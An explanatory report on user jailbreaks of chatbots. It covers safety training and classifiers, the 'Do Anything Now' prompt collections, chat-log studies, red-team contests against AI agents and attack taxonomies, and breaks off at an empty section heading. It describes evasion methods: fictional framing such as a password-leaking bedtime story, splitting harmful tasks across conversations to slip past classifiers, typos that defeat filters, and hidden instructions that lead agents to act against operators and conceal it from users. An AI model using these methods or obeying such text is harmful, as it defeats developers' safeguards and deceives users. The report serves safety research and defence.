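# What Jailbreak Attempts by Users Reveal About the Safety Training of Language Models

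## What a jailbreak is and what it gets around

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which their developers also train to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) compares the practice to that of early iPhone owners, who jailbroke their phones to change the background image or install pirated software. Jailbreaking a phone took specialist knowledge, but anyone who can write a sentence can try to jailbreak a chatbot. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people posted many screenshots of their successes on Twitter and Reddit, including the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which told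 the model to play a character without rules.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse requests late in its development. They begin with pretraining, in which they run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, when its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge, including any dangerous material that survived the filtering of the data, but it doesn't consistently answer questions, let alone decline them. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both.

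Next, developers train the base model to follow instructions. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests paired with good replies and adjust the model's weights until its replies resemble the examples.

Safety training uses the same tools for a narrower purpose. Developers add examples in which the model refuses harmful requests. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. In a common variant, a second AI model rates the answers using written principles. Many developers then add adversarial training, in which they build or collect jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. These stages overlap, and developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

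Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse. No line of code inside the model forbids anything, and because most chatbots pick their words partly by chance, they can refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. The model also keeps most of its knowledge from pretraining. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods to suppress that knowledge, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates the current ones as fragile. A jailbreak can therefore draw on what the model already knows, using wording that the tendency to refuse does not cover well. Such gaps are easy to find. For instance, researchers have found chatbots more prone to harmful behaviour in languages that are scarce in the training data. One influential account traces the gaps to conflict between safety and the model's other training goals, and to safety training that does not cover the full range of the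 model's abilities.

Suppose, for example, that a developer gives a chatbot the password "marigold" with an instruction never to reveal it. A user asks for the password, and the model refuses. The user then asks for a bedtime story in which an old gatekeeper whispers the password to his granddaughter. The model writes the story, and the gatekeeper whispers "marigold". The request for a story looks very little like the direct questions the model has learned to refuse. The story also needs a password, and the only one in the conversation is the real one.

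### The layers around the model

Companies seldom rely on trained refusals alone. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safety classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company also analyses past use for patterns of misuse, and Anthropic counts access controls as a further layer. Security engineers call this approach defence in depth. Each layer will miss some attacks, and the hope is that another layer will stop them.

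A jailbreak that gets past one layer of protection often fails against another, because the layers check different things. In a game where the model is trained to keep the password "marigold" secret, a request for a bedtime story about a gatekeeper gets past the trained refusal, but a filter that scans every answer for "marigold" would block the story. A user who asked for a poem whose lines begin with the letters of the password might get past that filter, provided the model agreed to write the poem. Account monitoring can lead to the closure of an account that requests twenty gatekeeper stories in an evening, but only after the model has revealed the password.

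Real attacks show the same unevenness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a strategy in which attackers break a harmful task into innocuous pieces and ask for each in a separate conversation. Each piece may get past both the model and a classifier that reads one exchange at a time, and only a monitor that can compare conversations has much chance of detecting the whole task. Other attackers target the classifier with unusual prompts that cause it to misjudge what it reads.

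Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced classifiers that learn from a written list of what the model may and may not help with. The list permits help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the class that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. Jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a model protected only by its safety training. Anthropic later reported that adding the classifiers reduced this rate to 4.4%, which means the extra layer stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have got past the trained refusals.

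Classifiers make it harder to learn about the model itself from jailbreak attempts. A successful jailbreak of the full system means that both the model's trained refusal and the classifiers failed. But a blocked request may mean only that a classifier stopped it, which doesn't show whether the model would have refused. With Fable 5, the system notifies the user after a block and passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the answer the user sees comes from a different model. The same prompt can also get different results on different accounts, because Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers after checking their identity and security practices.

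Extra layers produce more false positives, meaning harmless requests that the model refuses or a classifier blocks. A filter on the word "marigold", for example, would block questions about gardening. An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attack but blocked far too many ordinary requests. The updated version was similarly robust on artificial tests while raising refusals by only 0.38%. For Fable 5, the company deliberately accepted many more false positives. It set the classifiers to block a band of cybersecurity requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary therefore unlocks mostly harmless answers, which the company might have been content to allow.

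### What does not count as a jailbreak

A model sometimes answers a harmful request that nobody has disguised. The user has not got around anything in that case. Either safety training failed or the developer never meant to forbid the topic. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak attack as a transformation of a base prompt, which is the harmful request in plain words. The transformation might add a suffix or put the request into code. The paper also counts changes to a system's settings as attacks, which is wider than the everyday sense of the word. Leaving the prompt unaltered is the special case in which the transformation does nothing, and this plain request works as a control. If the chatbot revealed its password in response to one direct question in three, the bedtime story would explain much less of the attack's success.

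Prompt injection is a different attack, although people often confuse the two names, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the two by where the text comes from. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection targets an application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with text from an untrusted source. In the form that now causes the most worry, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them while working for a user. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is the victim here.

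The password game is close to the border between jailbreaks and prompt injections. It could count as an injection by Willison's wording, because the prompt combines a developer's secret with a stranger's text. The game also protects its secret with an instruction, while the refusals that matter in practice come from training. Anthropic publishes Claude's standing instructions and does not treat a leak of them as a security risk. Still, the game resembles a real jailbreak because the user gets indirectly what the model refuses to give directly.

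The last practice to distinguish from jailbreaking is retraining. Some developers release a model's weights for anyone to download, and a person who has them can train the refusals away with modest effort. Chouldechova and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis because the attacks require a different set-up. Retraining also changes the model, so the altered model's answers are poor evidence of how well the original's refusals hold up in conversation.

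### Counting successes, and how far one success reaches

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that a judge counts as successful ÷ all attempts

Suppose a tester asks the chatbot for the password directly 20 times and gets 20 refusals. The success rate is 0 ÷ 20, or 0%. The tester then requests the gatekeeper story 20 times, and the word "marigold" appears in 7 of the stories. The success rate is 7 ÷ 20, or 35%.

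The judge in this formula may be a person, a simple search for certain words, or another language model, and the choice can change the measured rate. If the gatekeeper in two more of the stories whispers "the orange flower that gardeners plant beside tomatoes", a word search still finds 7 successes, but a human reader might well count 9, which would raise the rate to 45% with no change in the model's behaviour. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how such choices about counting and judging alter researchers' conclusions. Chance adds to the uncertainty, because 7 successes in 20 tries are compatible with a true rate between roughly 18% and 57%.

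A success rate also doesn't measure how many kinds of forbidden behaviour a technique unlocks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. The gatekeeper story is narrow if it works only for this password, even if it works every time, and universal if it also gets the model to write malware and instructions for making poisons. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most, partly because a serious crime tends to involve many steps and a broad technique is more likely to help with all of them.

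The distinction has already mattered politically. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon and elsewhere jailbroke it, and Anthropic withdrew the model from the public for over two weeks. The company maintained that the finding was at most a narrow jailbreak, while the think tank CNAS (2026) called its exact severity contested.

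### Who attacks, and what they leave behind

Most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot are not criminals. In a survey of chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 129 respondents had tried a jailbreak to explore the system's limits, 121 for entertainment and 120 to get specific information. Women made up 42.2% of the sample but 26% of the jailbreakers. Chat logs from users like these contain both failed and successful attempts. Researchers have analyzed large collections of such logs, as in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025).

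Hobbyists' attempts are more public. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 who were openly attacking models, including professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Most had no common name for what they were doing. They did it out of curiosity and for fun, and they borrowed freely from one another. A few kept collections of prompts that the model developers came to use. People have continued to trade prompts in chat communities. *PrompTrend* (2025), a project that monitors online platforms for new attacks, first found 42.9% of its jailbreaks on the chat service Discord. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes amateurs with a civic purpose, who try to jailbreak suspicious social media accounts to expose them as bots.

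Paid testers attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses, which is called red-teaming, and they produce bug reports and contest entries. Anthropic offers substantial rewards for universal jailbreaks, and one recent crowd-sourcing effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Academic researchers publish papers and datasets, which often include thousands of computer-generated attacks that no ordinary user would type.

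Criminals have the strongest reason to hide their jailbreaks. The threat-intelligence group Open Measures found them trading jailbreaks mainly on 4chan, Discord and Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for signs of this trade. Otherwise, the evidence of a criminal jailbreak is usually an account that a company has detected and closed, so jailbreaks that nobody detects may leave no public record.

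All of this material helps developers fix models. A developer who reads the seven leaking stories learns which kind of request to train against next, but it is harder to say what the stories show about the model itself. The leak might come from a small gap in the training examples, which a few hundred more stories would close. Or the model might have learned only a habit of refusing one sort of question, not anything like a general disposition to keep secrets, in which case the next leak will come in some other form. It is similarly unclear what the chat logs, the shared prompts and the misuse cases show about the model.

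## Attacks collected from chat logs, online communities and contests

Researchers have collected jailbreaks from people who attacked models on their own initiative and from recruits who worked under rules and deadlines, often for prize money. The two groups want different things, and ordinary users might not bother with a technique that wins a contest.

### Prompts that people shared in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented the best-known early collection in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts from ChatGPT's first year (December 2022 to December 2023), drawing on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags. As a check, three people independently sorted a sample of 400 prompts into jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost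 perfectly.

Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, sharing nine each on average. The most prolific, a Discord user, refined and shared 36 over 250 days. This user quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of similar texts, which they call "communities". They counted the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into every other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find clusters in the resulting network. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. These smaller families typically involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts across seven sources. The most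 widespread family contained the original "Do Anything Now" prompt and its close variants. It first appeared on Reddit in January 2023, reached other forums about a month later, and stopped spreading in October.

The researchers suggest that people copy and vary prompts that work, while the rest disappear, but their tests only weakly support this. Prompts from the large families succeeded against GPT-3.5 69% of the time, compared with 64% for a sample of 129 prompts from the small families. A difference that small can hardly explain why one family lasts five times as long as another. Luck and visibility probably mattered too.

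New jailbreak families usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites about 23 days later. But one family took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other not to post it in public, where developers might notice it. From September 2023, over three quarters of new jailbreaks came from the websites. A collection like this leaves out prompts that nobody thought worth posting and prompts that people kept private.

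To measure how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took 13 topics restricted by OpenAI's usage policy and had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each. They combined every question with 55 jailbreaks, five from each large family, and asked each combination five times. That makes 13 × 30 × 55 × 5 = 107,250 attempts, which they ran on six models. They also asked the questions plainly, as a control. These are some of the results for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5:

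| Topic | Plain question | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5% | 52% | 100% |
| Fraud | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| All 13 topics | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |

The overall average combines quite different results for crime and lobbying. The model refused nearly every plain question about crime, and an average jailbreak got an answer about half the time or more. It rarely refused plain questions about lobbying, and the jailbreaks made it less helpful on that topic. In one case, the model took on the character that the jailbreak had given it and declined to write campaign emails because that was not its purpose.

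The best prompts also worked on models they were not written for. On Google's PaLM 2, the most effective prompt succeeded 91% of the time, while the average prompt raised the success rate by less than three percentage points over a plain question.

The average success rate of the large families fell from 67% on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to 10% on the version of 6 November. The new version still answered restricted questions asked without a jailbreak 42% of the time, so on average these prompts now made an answer less likely. It refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request was placed inside one of them. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts. The safeguard seems to have relied on their wording, because putting typos into 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%. Three prompts from the small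 families still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes.

These models are long out of date, and developers have since added separate classifiers to many of their chatbots. But the episode shows how a developer can stop nearly all the known attacks without making the model less willing to answer the underlying questions.

### Chat logs and the complexity of attacks

Chat logs include failed jailbreak attempts, which forum posts rarely do. Much of the research draws on two large public collections of these logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a public website where people could try out different chatbots. WildChat comes from apps that offered free access to GPT models to people who agreed to share their conversations, according to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time. People planning crimes had good reason to avoid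 services that would share their conversations.

Individual users are also hard to follow through the logs. WildChat identifies them only by a scrambled version of their IP address. After removing addresses that looked like shared networks, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* kept 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 each. A user who spent a month refining a jailbreak from several places would appear as several people who each tried briefly.

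In July 2025, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, by Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, pooled these two logs with four smaller datasets to get 2.2 million conversations. It classed 36,288 of them as successful jailbreaks and 73,941 as failed ones. The researchers then sampled about 104,000 conversations and measured the complexity of the users' messages in 12 ways, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and compressibility. The messages used to jailbreak a system were hardly more complex than those in normal use, although the researchers had expected them to be.

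They expressed the differences as Cliff's delta, a statistic that compares two groups by pairing every member of one with every member of the other:

δ = share of pairs in which the first group scores higher − share in which it scores lower

Suppose three attacks are 10, 20 and 30 words long, and three ordinary messages are 5, 15 and 25 words long. The attack is longer in six of the nine possible pairs of an attack and an ordinary message, and shorter in three, so δ = 6/9 − 3/9 = 0.33. A value of 1 would mean that every attack is longer than every ordinary message, and a value of 0 would mean that neither group tends to be longer. The statistic is useful with very large datasets, in which even trivial differences are statistically significant.

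The mean delta in the study was 0.016. If there are no ties, that corresponds to one group scoring higher in 50.8% of pairs and lower in 49.2%. The mean slightly understates the differences because positive and negative values cancel out. For example, successful jailbreaks were longer than normal messages (δ = 0.20) but used a less varied vocabulary (δ = −0.18), and these values average to almost zero. A more informative result is that 33 of the 36 deltas were smaller than 0.15 in magnitude, the level below which the researchers consider a difference negligible. Even the largest delta, for length, means only that a successful jailbreak is longer than a normal message about 60% of the time.

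The arithmetic is sound, but the labels are a serious problem. Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak as any conversation that produces harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, whatever the user intended. They couldn't read two million conversations, so they used automatic toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are based on things like insults, obscenity and threats. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the chatbot scored above 0.5, as a failed one if only the user did, and as normal otherwise.

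This rule misses polite requests for dangerous help. A courteous question about making a poison, answered in the tone of a chemistry textbook, would count as normal, as would the bedtime story in which a gatekeeper whispers the password. The rule also flags crude talk that isn't an attack. If someone swears at a chatbot and gets a joke full of swearing in return, the exchange would count as a successful jailbreak.

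Results from the 2023 prompt collection suggest that the toxicity rule would have missed almost every success of "Do Anything Now", the most famous jailbreak of the period. Shen and colleagues also scored the answers that their jailbreaks produced for toxicity, using a different program but the same threshold of 0.5. Only 0.01% of answers in the "Do Anything Now" family were toxic, compared with over 22% in a family whose prompts demanded profanity in every sentence.

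The study therefore mainly compares crude conversations with clean ones, and it does show that the crude ones are linguistically ordinary. Some independent evidence supports the broader claim that jailbreaks resemble normal prompts. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks landed close to harmless prompts for games and role-play. Their jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as other prompts, and length was also the biggest difference in the pooled logs.

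Chatbots also became less toxic. In WildChat, the only one of the datasets with dates over a long enough period, the toxicity of the answers dropped in June 2023 (δ = −0.217) and mostly stayed down, while users were as toxic as before. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and take it as a sign that safety mechanisms are improving. The drop looks real, but the "Do Anything Now" prompts and competing prompts worked almost as well on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version, so a model can apparently become less toxic without becoming much harder to jailbreak.

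Even if one ignores the labels, the study doesn't show its boldest conclusion, that human jailbreaking has hit a natural ceiling and developers are therefore not in an endless arms race with ordinary users. The 12 measures describe language rather than ingenuity, and the gatekeeper story is clever even though a child could read it. The researchers also point out that none of their distributions followed a power law, in which a few cases are vastly larger than the rest, but many distributions that don't follow one also have no upper limit. Creo and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might develop more sophisticated attacks, which laypeople could then copy.

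Better labels would settle some of this, but there seems to be no 2026 log study that separates jailbreaks from other conversations. The public version of WildChat now runs to July 2025, but its maintainers have removed toxic prompts, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That removes most of what the toxicity rule counted as jailbreaks and may leave the polite ones it missed. When Reflection AI ran 100,000 of the remaining prompts through 13 models, the models refused only 1.7% to 4.3% of them, so anyone looking for attacks there would have to search through a lot of ordinary chat.

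Companies have more recent logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) draws on about 1.3 million conversations with OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the latest from March 2026. It tracks several problems, including whether the models complied with requests concerning crimes, but it doesn't separate users who disguised a request from users who simply asked.

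### Attackers by invitation

Four exercises with recruited attackers are well documented. In 2023 the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas let visitors attack chatbots, as TechRepublic described in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. In 2024 the data company Scale AI had professional testers attack several experimental defences. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Li, Han and colleagues, describes that exercise. The security company Gray Swan then ran two online contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), covers the other.

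| Exercise | Attackers | Targets | Attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 visitors | 8 chatbots | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 submissions |
| Scale AI, 2024 | Professional testers | 4 defences on one small model | Up to 3 people per task | 537 published jailbreaks |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 people | 22 models | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 successes |
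| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 people | 13 models | 271,588 | 8,648 successes |

At DEF CON each visitor had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model and a list of 21 challenges, which ranged from extracting a credit card number to getting the model to make discriminatory statements. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* notes that 220 community college students took part, so not all participants were experts. An average conversation lasted about nine messages. The official report found the chatbots rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into inaccuracies, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. A false statement is not usually a jailbreak, because few safeguards exist to prevent it, so the number of submissions is a poor measure of safety training.

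It may matter that some of the report's authors worked at Cohere and Google, whose models were among the targets. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* records their statement that they conducted the analysis independently.

DEF CON changed the task in 2024. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by a prize-winner, explains that participants had to find flaws missing from the model card, the document describing what a model is supposed to do, rather than one-off jailbreaks. Creo and colleagues included both years' conversations in their pooled logs, inspected a sample, and found that most were not jailbreak attempts. Some of the largest differences in their study were between these two events (δ = −0.45 for length), although both drew participants from the same convention, so the assigned task apparently affects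 the text at least as much as who takes part.

### Professionals with half an hour each

Scale AI's testers were much more experienced than the DEF CON participants. The vast majority had tested at least three leading language models before their release. They worked through 240 harmful tasks from HarmBench, a standard test set, against four defences that researchers had applied to a small model from Meta. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per task and could send many messages in a conversation, whereas most automated attacks at the time used a single message. If an attempt succeeded only in part, a second tester started from scratch, and a third could step in if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. GPT-4o then checked the jailbreaks that the human reviewers had approved.

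The human testers succeeded on between 52% and 88% of the tasks, depending on the defence. Li and colleagues also ran six attack programs and counted a task as a success if any of the six worked. On the three defences where both people and programs could be tested, the programs' combined success rates were 8%, 10% and 68%. The fourth defence, Cygnet, had withstood every automated attack in its developers' own tests, but people broke it on 70% of tasks. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and the published ones contain between five and six user messages each.

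The testers did less well when they lacked the relevant knowledge. In a separate experiment, they tried to recover facts about biology that researchers had tried to erase from a model through unlearning. The testers had no technical training in biosecurity and couldn't do it in half an hour, so Li and colleagues lifted the time limit. After a total of 240 hours, the testers had recovered the answers to 51% of 43 questions, compared with 26% for the six programs combined.

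The comparison with automated attacks is somewhat unfair because several people could work on the same task in turn, and Li and colleagues warn against reading too much into it. Still, three of the defences had seemed nearly secure against automated attacks, yet a person could break them in a quarter of an hour. The models in this experiment were small and are now old. In Gray Swan's contests, people made the same kind of effort against the leading commercial models of 2025.

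### Contests against AI agents

Participants in Gray Swan's contests attacked agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails or buying things. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the first contest, which ran for four weeks in March and April 2025. The organisers hid the models' names and offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. An AI system judged the entries, and participants could appeal to human experts.

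Participants could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls both approaches prompt injection, but the direct one is closer to jailbreaking. Direct attacks worked in 5.7% of sessions and hidden instructions in 27.1%. Overall, attacks worked in 12.7% of sessions, but only about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, presumably because a session could contain several attempts. Claude models were the most resistant, but participants successfully attacked all 22 models on every type of task the models faced.

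Many of these successes had little to do with safety training. In one task, an agent selling medicines was instructed not to charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin, and participants won by getting it to charge $350. The agent violated its operator's instructions, but no developer trains a model specifically to refuse to overcharge for insulin. The attack closest to an ordinary jailbreak was persuading the agent in direct conversation to write prohibited content, such as malicious code, which succeeded in 4.8% of sessions.

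The second contest, from late 2025, had a $40,000 prize pool and dealt only with hidden instructions. Participants wrote a passage for an email, file or web page, which the organisers inserted into a prepared conversation between an agent and its user. The passage had to make the agent carry out a harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read, and in most tasks also conceal this in its answer to the user. Participants could see the whole conversation and the exact action required, which a real attacker usually couldn't, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the participants' success rates as an upper bound for one-shot attacks of this kind.

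The attacks' success rate varied widely between models. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of 19,600 attempts, and at least once on each of the 37 tasks in the final count. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of 12,000 attempts, on 13 of the tasks. General ability explained little of this difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but the success rate against Kimi K2 was 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the variation more to how each company trains its models.

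### How far attacks carry over, and who finds them

An attack found on one model often works on others. In the spring 2025 contest, a single template in which only the harmful request changed succeeded on 58% of tasks on one Gemini model and on 33% on models from Cohere and Meta. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. The organisers also tested selected attacks on two models that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, and both models were vulnerable too.

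The later contest showed that attacks carry over mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Of those that had beaten Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

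Dziemian and colleagues suggest that successful attacks on strong models exploit deeper weaknesses in how language models follow instructions. A simpler possible explanation is that robust models filter out weak attacks, so those that get through are likely to work on weaker models too. The figures fit both explanations. They are also a little unreliable, because many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, and participants who had seen a trick work on one model may have deliberately adapted it for others.

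The 50 most active participants, about a ninth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the attempts and a similar share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues also looked for universal attacks, meaning near-identical texts that worked on several tasks and models, and found five families. Four of the five families each came from a single person. The largest family presented everything as a simulation with a fake control panel and worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and nine models.

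Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Attackers kept finding ways to jailbreak even the strongest models, and effort seems to have mattered as much as talent. The ranking of the models is probably still sound, since most of them attracted between 130 and 160 attackers and those with more attackers did not do worse. The total number of successes is much less meaningful, because it depends on how a few dozen people chose to use their time over three weeks.

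### Uninvited and recruited attackers compared

In both the 2023 forums and the contests, a few devoted people kept trying, while many others tried only once or twice. But the devoted forum users continued for months, whereas contest participants averaged 585 attempts each over three weeks, and a visitor to DEF CON had less than an hour. A developer can learn little from 50-minute sessions about whether a model can withstand a determined person for a month.

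Attackers' motives affect what they produce. People who jailbreak out of curiosity or for fun have no reason to break a model twice in the same way, but people in a contest that pays by the number of successes do. The organisers of the late 2025 contest removed exact duplicates for each model and task, but a participant could still change a few words and be counted again. Scale AI's testers moved on to the next task as soon as they succeeded, so their incentive was different again.

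People who attack models on their own initiative also choose their own targets. In 2023 they mostly wrote prompts to which a user could add any question, and about 90% of the jailbreaks on the website FlowGPT were for GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 was already available. Recruited attackers get their tasks from the organisers, who tend to choose the newest models and the behaviour that worries them. Contests are therefore more useful for learning what might go wrong, but they are a poor guide to what users ask for.

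One advantage of contests for studying safety training itself is that organisers can leave out other layers of protection. In the late 2025 contest, the organisers asked companies to switch off any extra filters, so attacks that failed did so against the model alone.

However, the contests have been moving away from jailbreaks. Reflection AI lists more rounds of the prompt injection contest in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, plus a separate three-week prompt injection challenge. These contests provide new public evidence on hidden instructions every few months, but the large public collections of prompts that users write to get past refusals end in the summer of 2025.

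## The forms of manipulation that recur

Forum users, students and professional testers keep coming up with the same few jailbreaks, such as asking for a story or claiming to do research. Researchers sort thousands of prompts and conversations into types to find out which are common and which work, and their results depend heavily on how they sort them.

### How researchers label attacks

The traditional way to identify recurring forms of manipulation is to read the prompts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreaks from forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. Three researchers each read the prompts and listed the patterns they saw, then merged their lists into ten patterns in five categories. Two people then labelled the prompts with this scheme.

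Two labellers will agree on some prompts by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 prompts into "fiction" and "other", each puts half under "fiction", and they agree on 90. They would have agreed on about 50 by guessing, so κ = (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. The labellers in *Don't Listen To Me* reached a κ of 0.873. That is high, but it only means that people can apply the scheme consistently. They might apply a different scheme just as consistently and get quite different groups.

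Larger collections of attacks need automated sorting. For the late 2025 contest on hidden instructions, Dziemian and colleagues had a language model tag each attack with up to eight strategies, which produced over 150,000 descriptions. An algorithm grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, a second model condensed the clusters, and the researchers settled by hand on 27 strategies. Other projects label the parts of a prompt. In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), a specially trained model splits a single prompt into tactics, such as forceful language and a dictated opening. WildTeaming drew its tactics from chat logs and grouped them into 5,700 clusters.

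### Sorting by construction and sorting by cause

Researchers can classify jailbreaks by how they are constructed or by why they work. Suppose a model that was told to keep the password "marigold" secret writes a bedtime story in which a gatekeeper whispers it. Anyone can see from the text that the attack used fiction, but the text alone doesn't show why it worked. The model's training to write good stories may have outweighed the instruction to keep the secret, or the model may never have learned to keep secrets inside stories. Attacks that look different may also share a cause. A request in a rare language and a request in a cipher may both succeed because safety training mostly covered plain English.

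*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents PIAtlas, a scheme that sorts attacks only by how they are built, ignoring what the attacker wants, how the text reaches the model and how the attacker found it. Each of its six classes corresponds to a part of the text that an attacker can change without changing the request. The table shows how often each class occurs in 4,663 attack templates from research benchmarks and in 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant that had working defences.

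| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | 35% | 76% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or the model's role | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer | 8% | 12% |
| Obfuscation | How easy the text is to read | 5% | 69% |

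Most attacks belong to several classes. PIAtlas covers prompt injection and excludes jailbreak-only collections, but jailbreaks use many of the same constructions.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels and quoted the words that justified each one. As a check, Damianakis labelled 300 of the attacks without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of classes matched with an F1 score of 0.97:

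F1 = 2 × matching labels ÷ (labels from the model + labels from the person)

That score is impressive but a little inflated. Nearly every attack contains some instruction manipulation, so giving every benchmark template that label alone would already score about 0.68. With only one human labeller, there is also no way to know how well two people would agree.

PIAtlas contains some theory about causes. Damianakis and Psounis derive its six classes from six decisions that a model supposedly makes, such as working out who wrote a piece of text, and they describe this as a simplified picture of the model's behaviour. Any account of what a model "misjudges" in an attack calls for the same caution, because it is a plausible interpretation of behaviour observed from the outside, and testing it takes experiments.

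### An exercise with 48 students

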